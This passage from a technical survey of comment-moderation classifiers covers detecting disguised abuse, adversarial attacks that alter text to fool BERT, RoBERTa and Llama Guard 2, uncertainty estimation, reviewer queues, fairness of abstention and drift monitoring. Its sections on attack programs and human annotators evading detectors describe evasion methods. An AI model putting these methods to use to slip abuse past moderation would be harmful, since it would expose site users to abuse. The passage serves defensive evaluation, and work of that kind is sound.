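The full method did best of the four on all three datasets, but its advantage is less useful for comments, which are often as short as the film sentences. It caught only 48.0% of those sentences when the attack was subtler. A 10% false-alarm rate is also high for a busy site. If 100 of 10,000 comments are disguised, a detector with the 66.1% rate finds 66 of them and wrongly flags 990 normal comments. None of the tests used toxic comments, and Yoo and colleagues don't report false alarms by dialect or language.

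One test of the method used an attacker who knows about it. After the classifier's prediction flips, this attacker keeps changing words until the classifier is at least 90% confident in the wrong answer, which moves the text's vector closer to normal examples of the wrong class. On film reviews, the detector's AUROC fell from 95–99% to 92–95%. Detectors based on perplexity and word frequency did slightly better, because the stronger attack had to change more words. Brief extra training on 80 previously detected texts recovered part of the loss.

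An attacker with full access to the model can evade the density score completely, although Yoo and colleagues found that the resulting texts had more grammatical errors and drifted further from the original meaning. These flaws may not deter someone writing a new insult, who has no original to preserve. The method also has no obvious way to detect implied abuse. If the classifier gives "You would lose a debate to a doorstop" a vector typical of harmless text, the sentence's density score will be normal.

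### Learning from people who try to fool the classifier

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), which produced DynaHate, used people instead of programs to try to fool the classifier. The twenty annotators saw the classifier's predictions immediately, and the researchers retrained the classifier on the new texts after each round.

From the second round on, half of the texts were small edits that reversed the correct label, for example by changing the target from a minority group to the local council. The classifier learns from these pairs that a harsh phrase is hateful only in some contexts, which should reduce false alarms of the kind HateCheck exposes. Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first round's model to 95% for the last, and the annotators fooled the later models less often. However, HateCheck is a favorable test for this method because the two projects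 share authors and both drew on published lists of classifiers' known weaknesses.

The annotators' habits also affected the results. Some reused sentence templates, which made their texts easy to classify, so the researchers banned templates. Performance dropped substantially on texts by annotators whose work the model had never seen, so the researchers drew about half of each test set from such annotators. A site that hires a few people to attack its classifier should do the same, or it may overestimate how well the classifier detects disguised abuse written by anyone else.

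This is the most realistic of the tests against informed writers because the annotators could see and exploit the classifier's mistakes. But the test lasted four rounds, while writers on a live site keep adapting. Di Bonaventura and colleagues found that further rounds did not help classifiers handle changes in language over time.

Adversarial collections can also distort a classifier if they contain too little harmless text. Górski and colleagues tested on a Polish set of disguised and provocative prompts, 97% of which belonged to the "crime" category. A system that gave every text only the crime label had a micro F1, which pools all categories, of 0.910. When they chose the classifier's thresholds using this set, it flagged every safe text as crime. Choosing the thresholds on more balanced data fixed this but lowered recall on the disguised prompts.

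### Asking a language model to decode the message

Since coded words often look ordinary, several recent projects use a large language model to interpret comments instead of measuring how unusual they are. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) give the model a list of the mechanisms people use to encode meaning. They tested three language models on 2,000 labelled posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Detection was better with their list than with four existing lists or no list, both for whole posts and for the coded phrases within them. A list of mechanisms may stay useful longer than a glossary of coded words, because a new coded word can use an old mechanism.

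Explaining what a dog whistle is seems to help language models decode even very specialised language. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of how well language models decode extremist slang, describes an earlier experiment by Mendelsohn and colleagues with a glossary of about 300 dog whistles. The model was better at giving their hidden meanings when the prompt included a definition of "dog whistle". *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) recommends the more traditional approach of adding known coded terms to platforms' moderation systems. That will catch the listed terms, but writers can switch to another term as soon as one stops working.

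Models that decode disguised language can also raise false alarms. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tests language models on coded language in Chinese customer reviews, where the phrase in its title is a disguised complaint about food. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but had lower precision, Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1. Finding coded language isn't enough to detect abuse, because the hidden message may be harmless, as it is in the title's example. Both this study and Firoozfar and colleagues' experiment used existing posts, so the results don't show how writers would respond to such a detector.

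### Machine-written abuse

A language model can produce toxic text that differs from the human comments most classifiers were trained on, and a program can then alter that text to avoid detection. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) compare defences against such alterations in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on human comments from Jigsaw and machine-written statements from ToxiGen. An attack program with full access to each classifier then replaced words until the classifier's label changed.

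They tried three defences. Head suppression switches off the two of the model's 144 attention heads that contributed most to the wrong classifications. Attention heads are the components that combine information from different words. Adversarial training makes small changes to the word vectors during training, designed to cause errors. Augmentation adds altered texts to the training data. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in percent.

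| Defence | Jigsaw, unaltered | Jigsaw, altered | ToxiGen, unaltered | ToxiGen, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 0.0 | 86.2 | 0.0 |
| Head suppression | 93.9 | 73.1 | 85.5 | 29.8 |
| Adversarial training | 94.9 | 69.0 | 86.9 | 38.7 |
| Augmentation | 83.6 | 59.1 | 86.5 | 58.9 |

Head suppression's apparently excellent results as a defence on Jigsaw were measured mostly on comments that were not disguised abuse. The attack started from 7,400 comments, of which only 583 were toxic, and succeeded 2,415 times. At least 1,832 of those successes, or 76%, must therefore be harmless comments that the attack made look toxic. A model that labelled every comment harmless would be right on at least 76% of the successes, a higher accuracy than head suppression achieved.

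Furniturewala and Zubiaga's other results suggest that head suppression works partly by making the model less likely to call anything toxic. Switching off the two heads lowered accuracy on unaltered comments by 1.7 percentage points when 10% were toxic and by 36.9 points when 90% were. These figures imply that recall on toxic comments fell by about 41 points, which makes this defence a poor choice for catching disguised abuse in Jigsaw-style comments.

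The ToxiGen results are more relevant because about 45% of RoBERTa's altered texts were toxic. Augmentation raised accuracy on those texts to 58.9% without reducing accuracy on unaltered text. On Jigsaw, however, it lowered accuracy on unaltered comments by 11 points. Only about 8% of those comments were toxic, so even if the model missed all of them, it must also have flagged at least 9% of the harmless comments.

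The attack program had full access to the original classifiers, but it was not run against the repaired ones. The results therefore show only how well each defence handles disguises created to fool the original classifiers. In addition, all the machine-written texts come from GPT-3, a model from 2020.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also checked whether texts that fooled BERT or RoBERTa would fool Llama Guard 2, a larger moderation model from Meta. On ToxiGen, 8% to 15% of these texts also fooled Llama Guard 2, but among toxic texts the rate was 31% to 42%. A second model would therefore catch some of the disguised abuse that the first one missed, but would often miss it too.

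## Setting the threshold and sending comments to human reviewers

To use a novelty score, a site has to choose a threshold and decide what happens to the comments above it. Familiar comments usually far outnumber unfamiliar ones, so even a low false-alarm rate can fill the moderators' queue with familiar comments.

### How many flagged comments are really unfamiliar

Suppose a site receives a million comments a day, and 1% of them (10,000) are unfamiliar. The operator sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar comments and flags the other 5%. The next table applies two FPR95 figures from Abbas and colleagues' ToxiGen test to this site and adds a detector that flags every unfamiliar comment.

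| Detector | FPR95 | Unfamiliar comments flagged | Familiar comments flagged | Share of flags that are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 84.9% | 1,510 | 49,500 | 3% |
| Synthetic outliers | 12.7% | 8,730 | 49,500 | 15% |
| No misses | 0% | 10,000 | 49,500 | 17% |

At this threshold, even a detector that misses nothing is wrong about five of every six comments it flags. If u is the share of comments that are unfamiliar, c the share of those that the detector catches, and a the share of familiar comments that it flags, then the share of flags that are unfamiliar is

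uc / (uc + (1 − u)a)

With the catch rate c at 87.3%, the false-alarm rate a would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half of the flagged comments to be unfamiliar. Raising the threshold lowers a, but it also lowers c, and FPR95 doesn't show by how much. A developer should therefore measure the catch rate at a false-alarm rate that the site can handle.

The result also depends on u, the share of comments that are unfamiliar, which changes with the news. If a major event raises u to 10%, the detector trained on synthetic outliers flags 87,300 unfamiliar comments and 45,000 familiar ones. Two-thirds of the flagged comments are then unfamiliar, but the queue more than doubles, from 58,230 comments to 132,300.

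### Working back from reviewer capacity

If a moderator can review 500 comments a day, a queue of 58,230 would take about 116 moderators. A site with 20 moderators can review only 10,000, so it has to start from that number:

1. Subtract the reviews needed for user reports and random checks. If these take 2,000, the detector can send 8,000 comments, or 0.8% of the day's total.
2. Score a recent sample of live comments. Held-out training comments would give too low a threshold, because they lack the unfamiliar comments that the site now receives.
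3. Set the threshold at the score that 0.8% of the sample exceeds.
4. Have moderators record which flagged comments are unfamiliar and which the classifier misjudged.

The random checks are necessary because moderators otherwise see only the comments that users report or the detector flags, so they can't estimate how much abuse both miss.

A threshold chosen this way soon goes out of date. If a new subject raises the share of comments above it from 0.8% to 2%, moderators receive 20,000 comments and have time for 8,000. Retraining the classifier can also change the scale of its scores, so the old threshold no longer flags the same share. The operator could instead send moderators the 8,000 highest-scoring comments each day. This keeps the workload constant, but if many harmless comments about a new subject score highly, comments containing a new insult may not be reviewed.

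*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) tests a fixed threshold. Its baseline system sends a comment to review when the classifier's confidence is below 0.965. The experimenters chose that value on clean English and kept it for every test condition, including text that mixes languages. They compare this baseline with a system that sends a comment to review when different views of the comment lead to different moderation decisions. A developer can copy the design by choosing a threshold on old comments and counting how many later ones it would send to review.

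A site with flexible staffing could set the threshold by weighing the harm of a wrong verdict against the cost of a review. If that harm is equivalent to the cost of ten reviews, a review is worthwhile whenever the probability of error is above 10%, but a novelty score doesn't measure that probability.

### Whether moderators should look for novelty or for errors

Reviewing comments flagged as unfamiliar can be an inefficient way to find the classifier's errors. Suppose the classifier misjudges 30% of unfamiliar comments and 5% of familiar ones, whether or not a detector flags them. Moderators would then find errors in 5.3% of comments picked at random, 5.7% of those flagged using the energy score, and 8.7% of those flagged by the detector trained on synthetic outliers.

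*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a more basic objection, that scores taken from a classifier don't measure unfamiliarity. Low confidence shows that the classifier doesn't clearly favor one label, and a large distance shows that its internal vector for the input is unusual, but neither shows that the input came from a different distribution. A model trained to distinguish cars from trucks can confidently label a dog a truck if the dog has a feature that distinguishes trucks from cars.

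Most of their experiments use images, but one uses text. They took a language model trained on MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs described earlier, and tested whether its confidence could detect pairs from two other collections. FPR95 was above 95% on one and above 92% on the other, compared with 95% for random guessing.

Li and colleagues also question whether a system should flag unfamiliar inputs whose correct labels haven't changed. They would often prefer a classifier that labels such inputs correctly, and they found that training for detection can make it less accurate on them. Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on outliers, cut accuracy on altered images by more than 10%. A toxicity classifier trained this way with recipes as outliers might likewise misclassify more comments on a cookery forum.

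The best reply is that confidence can't warn of errors about which the classifier is confident. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, give this argument a mathematical form. Training data contain no information about the right labels for text outside the familiar region, so a classifier's verdicts there can be arbitrarily bad. For two classes, the prediction that minimises the worst possible loss is

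p(toxic) = P(familiar) × p_model + P(unfamiliar) × 0.5

If a classifier gives "Log off, turnip" a 2% chance of being toxic, and the comment has a 70% chance of being unfamiliar, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 36%. This changes a confident "harmless" verdict into a doubtful one that a moderator might check. But the formula does the same to the harmless comment about bread. It also requires the probability that a comment is unfamiliar, which Li and colleagues say classifier scores fail to measure.

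In the experiments described earlier, novelty flags would have wasted moderators' time on Arora and colleagues' business reviews but could have helped with their sentence pairs, where accuracy fell sharply. In Abbas and colleagues' BeaverTails tests, withholding the least confident verdicts left fewer errors than withholding verdicts on the most novel text. It is therefore reasonable to fill most of the review queue with comments the classifier is least confident about. A smaller share chosen by novelty could reveal errors in its confident verdicts, and the operator can adjust that share according to how many errors moderators find in it.

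### Ensembles, dropout sampling and SNGP

Several methods try to lower a classifier's confidence on unfamiliar text without training it on outliers. An ensemble consists of several copies of a classifier trained from different random starting weights. The copies tend to agree on comments like the training data and may disagree on others. Kivlichan and colleagues average the copies' probabilities to get p̄ and use p̄(1 − p̄) as the uncertainty score, which is highest when p̄ is 0.5. The score is the sum of two parts:

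p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

| Probabilities from ten copies | Average of p(1 − p) | Variance of p | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Five at 0.05 and five at 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.2025 | 0.25 |

In the first row, every copy is unsure about the comment, and annotators might be too. In the second, the copies are confident but disagree, which suggests a gap in the training data. Operators can use the total score to find uncertain classifications, but should try the variance alone to find new language.

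Copies trained on the same comments can also make the same mistake, and all ten might confidently classify "Log off, turnip" as harmless. Li and colleagues point out that disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, even on unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited familiar data, the copies would all agree, so disagreement could not be used to detect unfamiliar text.

Dropout sampling approximates an ensemble with one model. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but dropout sampling leaves it on and runs each comment through the model several times, with different parts switched off each time. This avoids training several models, but ten passes still take about ten times as long as one. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) proposes another way to avoid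 training several models, which is to combine the predictions of copies saved at different stages of a single training run.

SNGP, short for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, tries to make uncertainty depend on distance from the training data instead of distance from the boundary between the classes. Liu, Lin and colleagues make two changes to an ordinary classifier. Spectral normalisation limits the network's weights so that distances between its internal vectors roughly match distances between the inputs. A Gaussian process then replaces the last layer and gives each prediction a variance that grows with distance. In the simplest case, with a single noise-free training example at distance d, the variance is

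1 − e^(−d²)

The variance is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3. A high variance pulls the predicted probability towards 0.5. SNGP needs only one model and one pass, and Liu, Lin and colleagues found it competitive with an ensemble at detecting unfamiliar requests to a chatbot. The method still depends on a meaningful distance between texts, and "Log off, turnip" may be close to many harmless comments.

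### From Wikipedia to news sites

Kivlichan and colleagues tested these methods on toxicity classification with a real change in the source of comments. They trained BERT classifiers on Wikipedia discussion comments, then tested them on held-out Wikipedia comments and a million Civil Comments. The five methods were a single model, dropout sampling with ten passes, an ensemble of ten models, SNGP, and an ensemble of SNGP models. They trained each method once with the usual cross-entropy loss and once with focal loss, which gives less weight to comments the model already classifies easily.

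The tables below give averages over ten runs. The first two columns of figures measure how well each classifier separates toxic from harmless comments, and the last two measure how well its uncertainty score separates wrong predictions from right ones. ECE is the expected calibration error defined earlier, and the Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. Lower is better for both. All figures except the Brier score are percentages.

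**Wikipedia comments (familiar)**

| Loss | Method | AUROC | AUPR | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC for errors | AUPR for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Single model | 97.3 | 80.2 | 92.3 | 2.5 | 0.055 | 92.3 | 40.5 |
| | Dropout sampling | 97.3 | 80.1 | 92.7 | 2.0 | 0.051 | 92.8 | 40.2 |
| | Ensemble | 97.4 | 80.7 | 92.3 | 2.4 | 0.054 | 92.5 | 40.5 |
| | SNGP | 97.4 | 80.3 | 92.3 | 2.8 | 0.055 | 92.4 | 40.6 |
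| | SNGP ensemble | 97.4 | 80.5 | 92.3 | 2.8 | 0.055 | 92.5 | 41.6 |
| Focal | Single model | 97.3 | 80.4 | 94.8 | 14.9 | 0.063 | 94.1 | 38.0 |
| | Dropout sampling | 97.4 | 80.8 | 94.7 | 14.4 | 0.062 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| | Ensemble | 97.4 | 80.8 | 94.8 | 15.4 | 0.064 | 94.2 | 38.4 |
| | SNGP | 97.4 | 80.8 | 94.6 | 0.8 | 0.039 | 93.9 | 38.9 |
| | SNGP ensemble | 97.4 | 81.2 | 94.7 | 0.8 | 0.038 | 94.0 | 38.5 |

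**Civil Comments (unfamiliar)**

| Loss | Method | AUROC | AUPR | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC for errors | AUPR for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Single model | 78.0 | 66.9 | 96.3 | 1.3 | 0.025 | 94.1 | 35.8 |
| | Dropout sampling | 78.1 | 67.3 | 96.7 | 1.4 | 0.024 | 95.0 | 37.1 |
| | Ensemble | 78.5 | 67.4 | 96.3 | 1.4 | 0.024 | 94.2 | 34.8 |
| | SNGP | 77.0 | 66.7 | 96.4 | 0.7 | 0.025 | 94.6 | 36.6 |
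| | SNGP ensemble | 77.5 | 67.2 | 96.3 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 94.6 | 36.6 |
| Focal | Single model | 80.1 | 67.7 | 98.0 | 19.7 | 0.038 | 94.4 | 30.2 |
| | Dropout sampling | 80.1 | 67.9 | 97.9 | 19.0 | 0.036 | 94.8 | 31.9 |
| | Ensemble | 80.4 | 68.1 | 98.0 | 20.0 | 0.038 | 94.6 | 30.4 |
| | SNGP | 80.0 | 68.2 | 97.8 | 1.8 | 0.026 | 94.7 | 31.8 |
| | SNGP ensemble | 80.0 | 68.3 | 97.9 | 1.8 | 0.027 | 94.8 | 32.1 |

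The choice of method made little difference. On Civil Comments, the more elaborate methods changed the AUPR for errors by at most two points compared with a single model trained with the same loss.

Accuracy rose on the unfamiliar Civil Comments because only 2.5% of them were toxic, compared with 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments. A model that labeled every Civil Comment harmless would be more accurate, at about 97.5%, than all five models trained with cross-entropy.

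In Kivlichan and colleagues' figures for the single model with cross-entropy, uncertainty ranked errors at least as well on Civil Comments as on the original source. AUROC for errors, which doesn't depend on the share of verdicts that are wrong, rose from 92.3% to 94.1%. Kivlichan and colleagues read the lower AUPR for errors on Civil Comments as a decline in the quality of the uncertainty scores. But a random ranking's AUPR equals the share of verdicts that are wrong, and that share fell from 7.7% to 3.7%, so a lower AUPR doesn't by itself show that the ranking got worse.

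However, the Civil Comments figures are inconsistent. An AUROC of 78% means that in 22% of pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment, the harmless one got the higher toxicity score. With 2.5% of comments toxic, 3.7% of verdicts wrong and the usual cut-off of 0.5, that many misordered pairs would limit the AUROC for detecting errors to about 86%, well below the reported 94.1%. This may be because the two measures used different definitions of "toxic", since Civil Comments records the share of annotators who found a comment toxic. If so, part of the fall in AUROC from 97% to 78% may come from differences in the labels instead of the language.

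### Reviewing by uncertainty or by toxicity

Kivlichan and colleagues then simulated moderators who could review between 0.1% and 20% of comments. They sent the moderators either the comments with the highest predicted toxicity, which is a common practice, or those with the highest uncertainty. They measured the AUROC of the combined system after the moderators had corrected the verdicts they reviewed.

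Review by uncertainty gave the higher AUROC across models and review shares. On Wikipedia, it helped more than any change of model. Kivlichan and colleagues reported gains of about 1 point in AUROC and 5 points in AUPR. Review efficiency, the share of reviewed comments that the classifier had misjudged, rose by more than 30 points.

A queue ordered by toxicity starts with the most blatant comments, which the classifier usually gets right. Moderators reach the abuse it missed only after reviewing everything it called toxic. A queue ordered by uncertainty starts with borderline comments, including some that the classifier called toxic and some that it didn't.

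With more reviewers, ordering comments by toxicity can find more errors than ordering them by uncertainty. For models trained with cross-entropy, the toxicity order overtook the uncertainty order in review efficiency on Civil Comments once reviewers saw about 2% of comments. On Wikipedia, it gave higher combined accuracy when they saw more than 10%. Kivlichan and colleagues attribute this to false alarms outnumbering missed abuse, so a long enough toxicity queue includes many errors. A site that can review 1% of its comments should probably order them by uncertainty, while one that can review 10% should test both. Neither order uses a separate novelty score, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a score would have found errors that uncertainty missed.

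### What a review adds, and what a fallible reviewer takes away

Kivlichan and colleagues derive a simple formula for the accuracy of the combined system. If reviewers are always right, the final verdict is correct whenever the classifier was right, or when it was wrong and a reviewer saw the comment:

combined accuracy = P(classifier right) + P(classifier wrong and comment reviewed)

The second term is the share of comments reviewed multiplied by the share of those that the classifier got wrong, so

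combined accuracy = model accuracy + review share × review efficiency

For a classifier with 92.3% accuracy, reviewing 10% of comments with an efficiency of 40% raises accuracy to 92.3 + 0.10 × 40 = 96.3%. Random review has an efficiency equal to the classifier's error rate, 7.7%, so it raises accuracy to only 93.1%.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If they misjudge a share h of the comments they review, the formula becomes

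combined accuracy = model accuracy + review share × (review efficiency − h)

Review now helps only if the classifier makes more mistakes on the selected comments than the reviewers do. With h at 10%, the queue with 40% efficiency still raises accuracy to 95.3%, but random review lowers it slightly, to 92.1%.

An average h is probably too low for an uncertainty queue, because the queue collects comments on which people disagree. If seven of ten annotators call a comment an attack and the label follows the majority, a single reviewer drawn from the same group will contradict the label 30% of the time. With h at 30%, reviewing a tenth of comments at 40% efficiency raises accuracy by one percentage point instead of four. Novel comments cause a different problem, because a moderator who hasn't heard of the new meaning of "turnip" will approve the insult. The site may need moderators who know the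 slang, or several opinions per comment.

### How much to review

Andersen and Maalej (2022), in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, propose a stopping rule based on accuracy gains rather than reviewer capacity. They plot the combined accuracy of the classifier and reviewers against the share of comments reviewed, with the most uncertain comments reviewed first. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, while reviewing comments at random gives a straight line. They stop where the curve is furthest above the line. There the two have the same slope, so the classifier is no more likely to have misjudged the next comment in the queue than an average comment.

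They tested this on Wikipedia comments from a Jigsaw competition with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. With dropout sampling, the rule stopped sending comments to reviewers after 23.9% of them, and micro F1 rose from 94.1% to 99.37%. When every comment gets exactly one of two labels, micro F1 equals accuracy, so the formula above gives a review efficiency of about 22%. Reviewers corrected roughly 89% of the errors. The other 11% were not reviewed because the classifier's confidence in those verdicts was too high.

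On the site with a million comments a day, this rule would require 239,000 reviews, or about 478 moderators. The more elaborate uncertainty methods barely reduced the number of reviews, since the plain classifier reached 99.36% after 24.5% of comments were reviewed. Andersen and Maalej split their data at random and, like Kivlichan and colleagues, assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. Andersen and Maalej warn that the stopping point may no longer suit a site if its comments change, for example after an event.

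Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, found a similar pattern on Civil Comments, also with a random split. When the system withheld its least confident 30% of verdicts, the error rate on the remaining verdicts fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. These figures imply a review efficiency of about 16%.

### Groups for whom abstention works badly

Withholding low-confidence verdicts can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for a particular group. Suppose a group has 100 comments and the classifier misjudges 30 of them, 20 with high confidence. If the system withholds 40 low-confidence verdicts, including the other 10 errors, 20 of the remaining 60 verdicts are wrong, and the group's error rate rises from 30% to 33%.

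Jones, Sagawa and colleagues looked for this effect in five datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). For Civil Comments, they grouped comments by whether they were toxic and whether they mentioned Christianity. As the system withheld more verdicts, average accuracy rose, but accuracy for the worst-served group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. The researchers calculated that this group would have done better if the same numbers of right and wrong verdicts had remained but been spread randomly across the groups. It did worse than that because the classifier made many confident mistakes on its comments.

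Surana compared comments that mention an identity group with those that mention none. The table shows, in percentage points, how much higher the error rate was for comments about each group.

| Comments mentioning | No verdicts withheld | 10% withheld | 20% withheld | 30% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 19.9 | 13.1 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Muslims | 9.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Women | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

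The test set contained only 276 comments that mentioned white people and 247 that mentioned Muslims, so small differences may be due to chance. But the gap was at least 11 points at every level, which suggests that the classifier was too confident to abstain on many of the comments mentioning white people that it got wrong.

The two studies reached different results on one remedy, group DRO, which trains the classifier to do better on whichever group it currently performs worst on. Jones and colleagues found that, after this training, abstention improved accuracy for every group. In Surana's experiment, the overall error rate rose as the system abstained more often, because training had made the classifier's confidence a poor guide to whether it was correct. The studies used different groups and models, which may explain the difference. A developer who tries group DRO should check the error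 rate at several levels of abstention before deploying the classifier.

### Whose comments wait

These experiments group comments by whom they mention, which reveals little about who wrote them. Any novelty score, such as perplexity, may flag a dialect more often because the training data contain little of it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which examines abstention under discrimination law, warns that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups. A system that abstains when uncertain then gives some people an automated decision and sends others to a slower process.

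An acceptable overall false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. On the site described earlier, suppose that speakers of one dialect write 5% of the 990,000 familiar comments and that the detector flags 20% of theirs. If it flags 4.2% of everyone else's, the overall false-alarm rate is still about 5%, but the dialect speakers receive a fifth of all false alarms.

A better detector may not help people who write in a dialect that is almost absent from the training data. Their comments are unfamiliar, so a more accurate detector will flag more of them. These flags don't count as false alarms in any benchmark, even though the comments are harmless. Adding properly labelled comments in the dialect to the training data is a more direct remedy.

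The harm a flag does depends on what happens while the comment waits for review. If flagged comments are held back and each comment's chance of being flagged is independent, a dialect speaker who posts ten comments a day has an 89% chance of having at least one held, compared with 35% for another user. A reply that appears six hours late may miss the conversation. Delays also grow when flags arrive faster than reviewers can clear them. With 58,230 flags and 10,000 reviews a day, the backlog grows by about 48,000 comments each day.

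Removing whatever nobody has reviewed by a deadline would be much worse. If moderators reviewed a random 17% of flagged comments, the site would delete the other 83%. Dialect speakers would lose about 17% of all their comments and other users about 3.5%, even though nobody had judged those comments abusive. Some of those writers might leave, and the site would have even fewer examples of their language for training.

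A safer rule is to publish a flagged comment immediately and review it afterwards, unless the classifier also rates it as probably toxic, but readers will then see some new insults before a moderator does. When the classifier does rate a flagged comment as probably toxic, the operator can protect the writer by requiring a moderator's decision before removal. To check whether the rule is fair, the operator can ask speakers of the dialect to identify a sample of comments written in it, then compare the sample's flag rate, waiting times and approval rate with those of other comments.

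An operator could also abuse such a system. Rabanser shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny people service while its overall accuracy stays high. On a comment site, an operator could artificially lower the classifier's confidence on one group's comments so that they always wait for review. Rabanser's proposed defence includes auditing calibration. If the classifier reports 60% confidence on a group's comments but is right about 95% of them, an auditor has reason to suspect manipulation.

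## Watching the comment stream and updating the classifier

A detector that scores comments one at a time can miss a change that is clear in a large batch. Suppose a new subject raises the novelty scores of 5% of comments by one standard deviation. Such a comment scores higher than a random familiar comment only 76% of the time, so a sensible threshold misses most of them. But the stream's average score rises by 0.05 standard deviations. The averages of two batches of 10,000 comments typically differ by about 0.014 standard deviations by chance, so a rise of 0.05 is unlikely to be random.

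A batch monitor needs a reference window of comments from a period when the classifier worked well, a current window of recent comments, a measure of how much they differ, and a threshold at which someone investigates or retrains the classifier. The reference window determines which changes the monitor can detect. If the monitor compares each week with the week before, slow change may never trigger it. Comparing each week with the training period measures the total change, but also picks up seasonal subjects such as elections and football tournaments.

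### Testing whether two batches differ

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several two-sample tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. The simplest is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every value z, it takes the share of each window that scores below z, then finds the largest gap between the two shares:

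Z = max over z of |F_reference(z) − F_current(z)|

If 80% of reference comments but only 65% of current ones have a predicted toxicity below 0.2, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is at least 0.15. With 100 comments in each window, chance alone produces a gap above 0.19 about one time in twenty, so a gap of 0.15 would not be unusual. With 1,000 comments in each, that threshold falls to 0.06, and a gap of 0.15 is strong evidence of a change.

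A classifier's internal vector has many numbers, and testing each one separately creates many chances for a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Rabanser and colleagues also tried maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole vectors at once, and a domain classifier. Like the bag-of-words control described earlier, the domain classifier learns to tell old examples from new ones.

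They tested these methods on images of handwritten digits and small photographs, altered with noise, rotation and other changes. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the softmax outputs of an ordinary image classifier worked best overall. The table shows how often, in percent, that method detected a change.

| Share of images altered | 100 images in the current window | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
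| 10% | 25 | 54 | 66 |
| 50% | 53 | 72 | 85 |
| 100% | 64 | 84 | 86 |

The first row is the most relevant to moderation, because most comments in a new month resemble old ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for finding individual outliers may suit such cases better.

Results on comments are also likely to be weaker because a toxic-or-harmless classifier in effect provides one output to test, while an image classifier with ten classes provides ten. If the classifier confidently labels "Log off, turnip" as harmless, that output is similar to those for many other comments and barely changes the distribution of outputs. An operator could run the same tests on novelty scores or internal vectors, but these also miss some changes.

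A detected change may also be harmless. The tests detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits because the sixes slant slightly differently, but this didn't harm the classifier. With enough data, a significance test will detect almost any difference, and a site with a million comments a day should expect to find one every day. The operator therefore needs a trigger based on the size of the difference as well as its statistical significance.

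To check whether a shift hurts accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues label the examples that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, then measure the original classifier's accuracy on them. On a comment site, moderators could label 200 such comments. The toxicity classifier's accuracy on these comments would show whether it can handle what is new about them, but would not estimate its accuracy on the whole stream, because they are the most unusual comments.

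Repeated testing creates false alarms too. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise about 18 a year even if nothing changes. The tests also assume independent examples, but comments arrive in clusters, since one article can attract thousands of replies. Rabanser and colleagues left this problem for later work. They warn that their approach is not a defence against attackers, who could change their inputs without changing the numbers that the test examines.

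### Jensen-Shannon distance

Another way to compare windows is to count short runs of characters, such as "tur", "urn", "rni" and "nip" in "turnip". The Jensen-Shannon distance measures how much the shares of these runs differ. If P holds the reference shares, Q the current ones, and M their average, the distance is

JS(P, Q) = √[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)]

It is 0 when the windows have identical shares and 1 when they have no runs in common. In this invented example, only three runs occur:

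| Run | Reference share P | Current share Q | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| "ool" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| "urn" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The first sum is 0.152 and the second 0.064. Half of their total is 0.108, and its square root gives a distance of 0.33.

A fifth of the current window had to be completely new to produce that distance. If 1% of comments contained "turnip", and each comment had about 100 character runs, the word would account for about 0.06% of all runs. Even if those runs had never occurred before, the distance would be only about 0.02, and it would actually be smaller because "turn" and "return" already contain some of them.

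Chance can easily produce a larger distance than that. With 4,096 different runs and 6,500 comments per window, two random samples of the same text could differ by about 0.05. An operator can measure this chance difference by repeatedly splitting comments from one stable period in half, and set the trigger above the distances between the halves.

### DriftGuard's monitors

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine this distance with other monitors and retrain the classifier when any of them exceeds its threshold. They tested the system on two changes in the data. In the first, they trained a classifier on earlier Civil Comments and tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017. In the second, they trained on Jigsaw comments and tested on 3,000 of DynaHate's adversarial texts.

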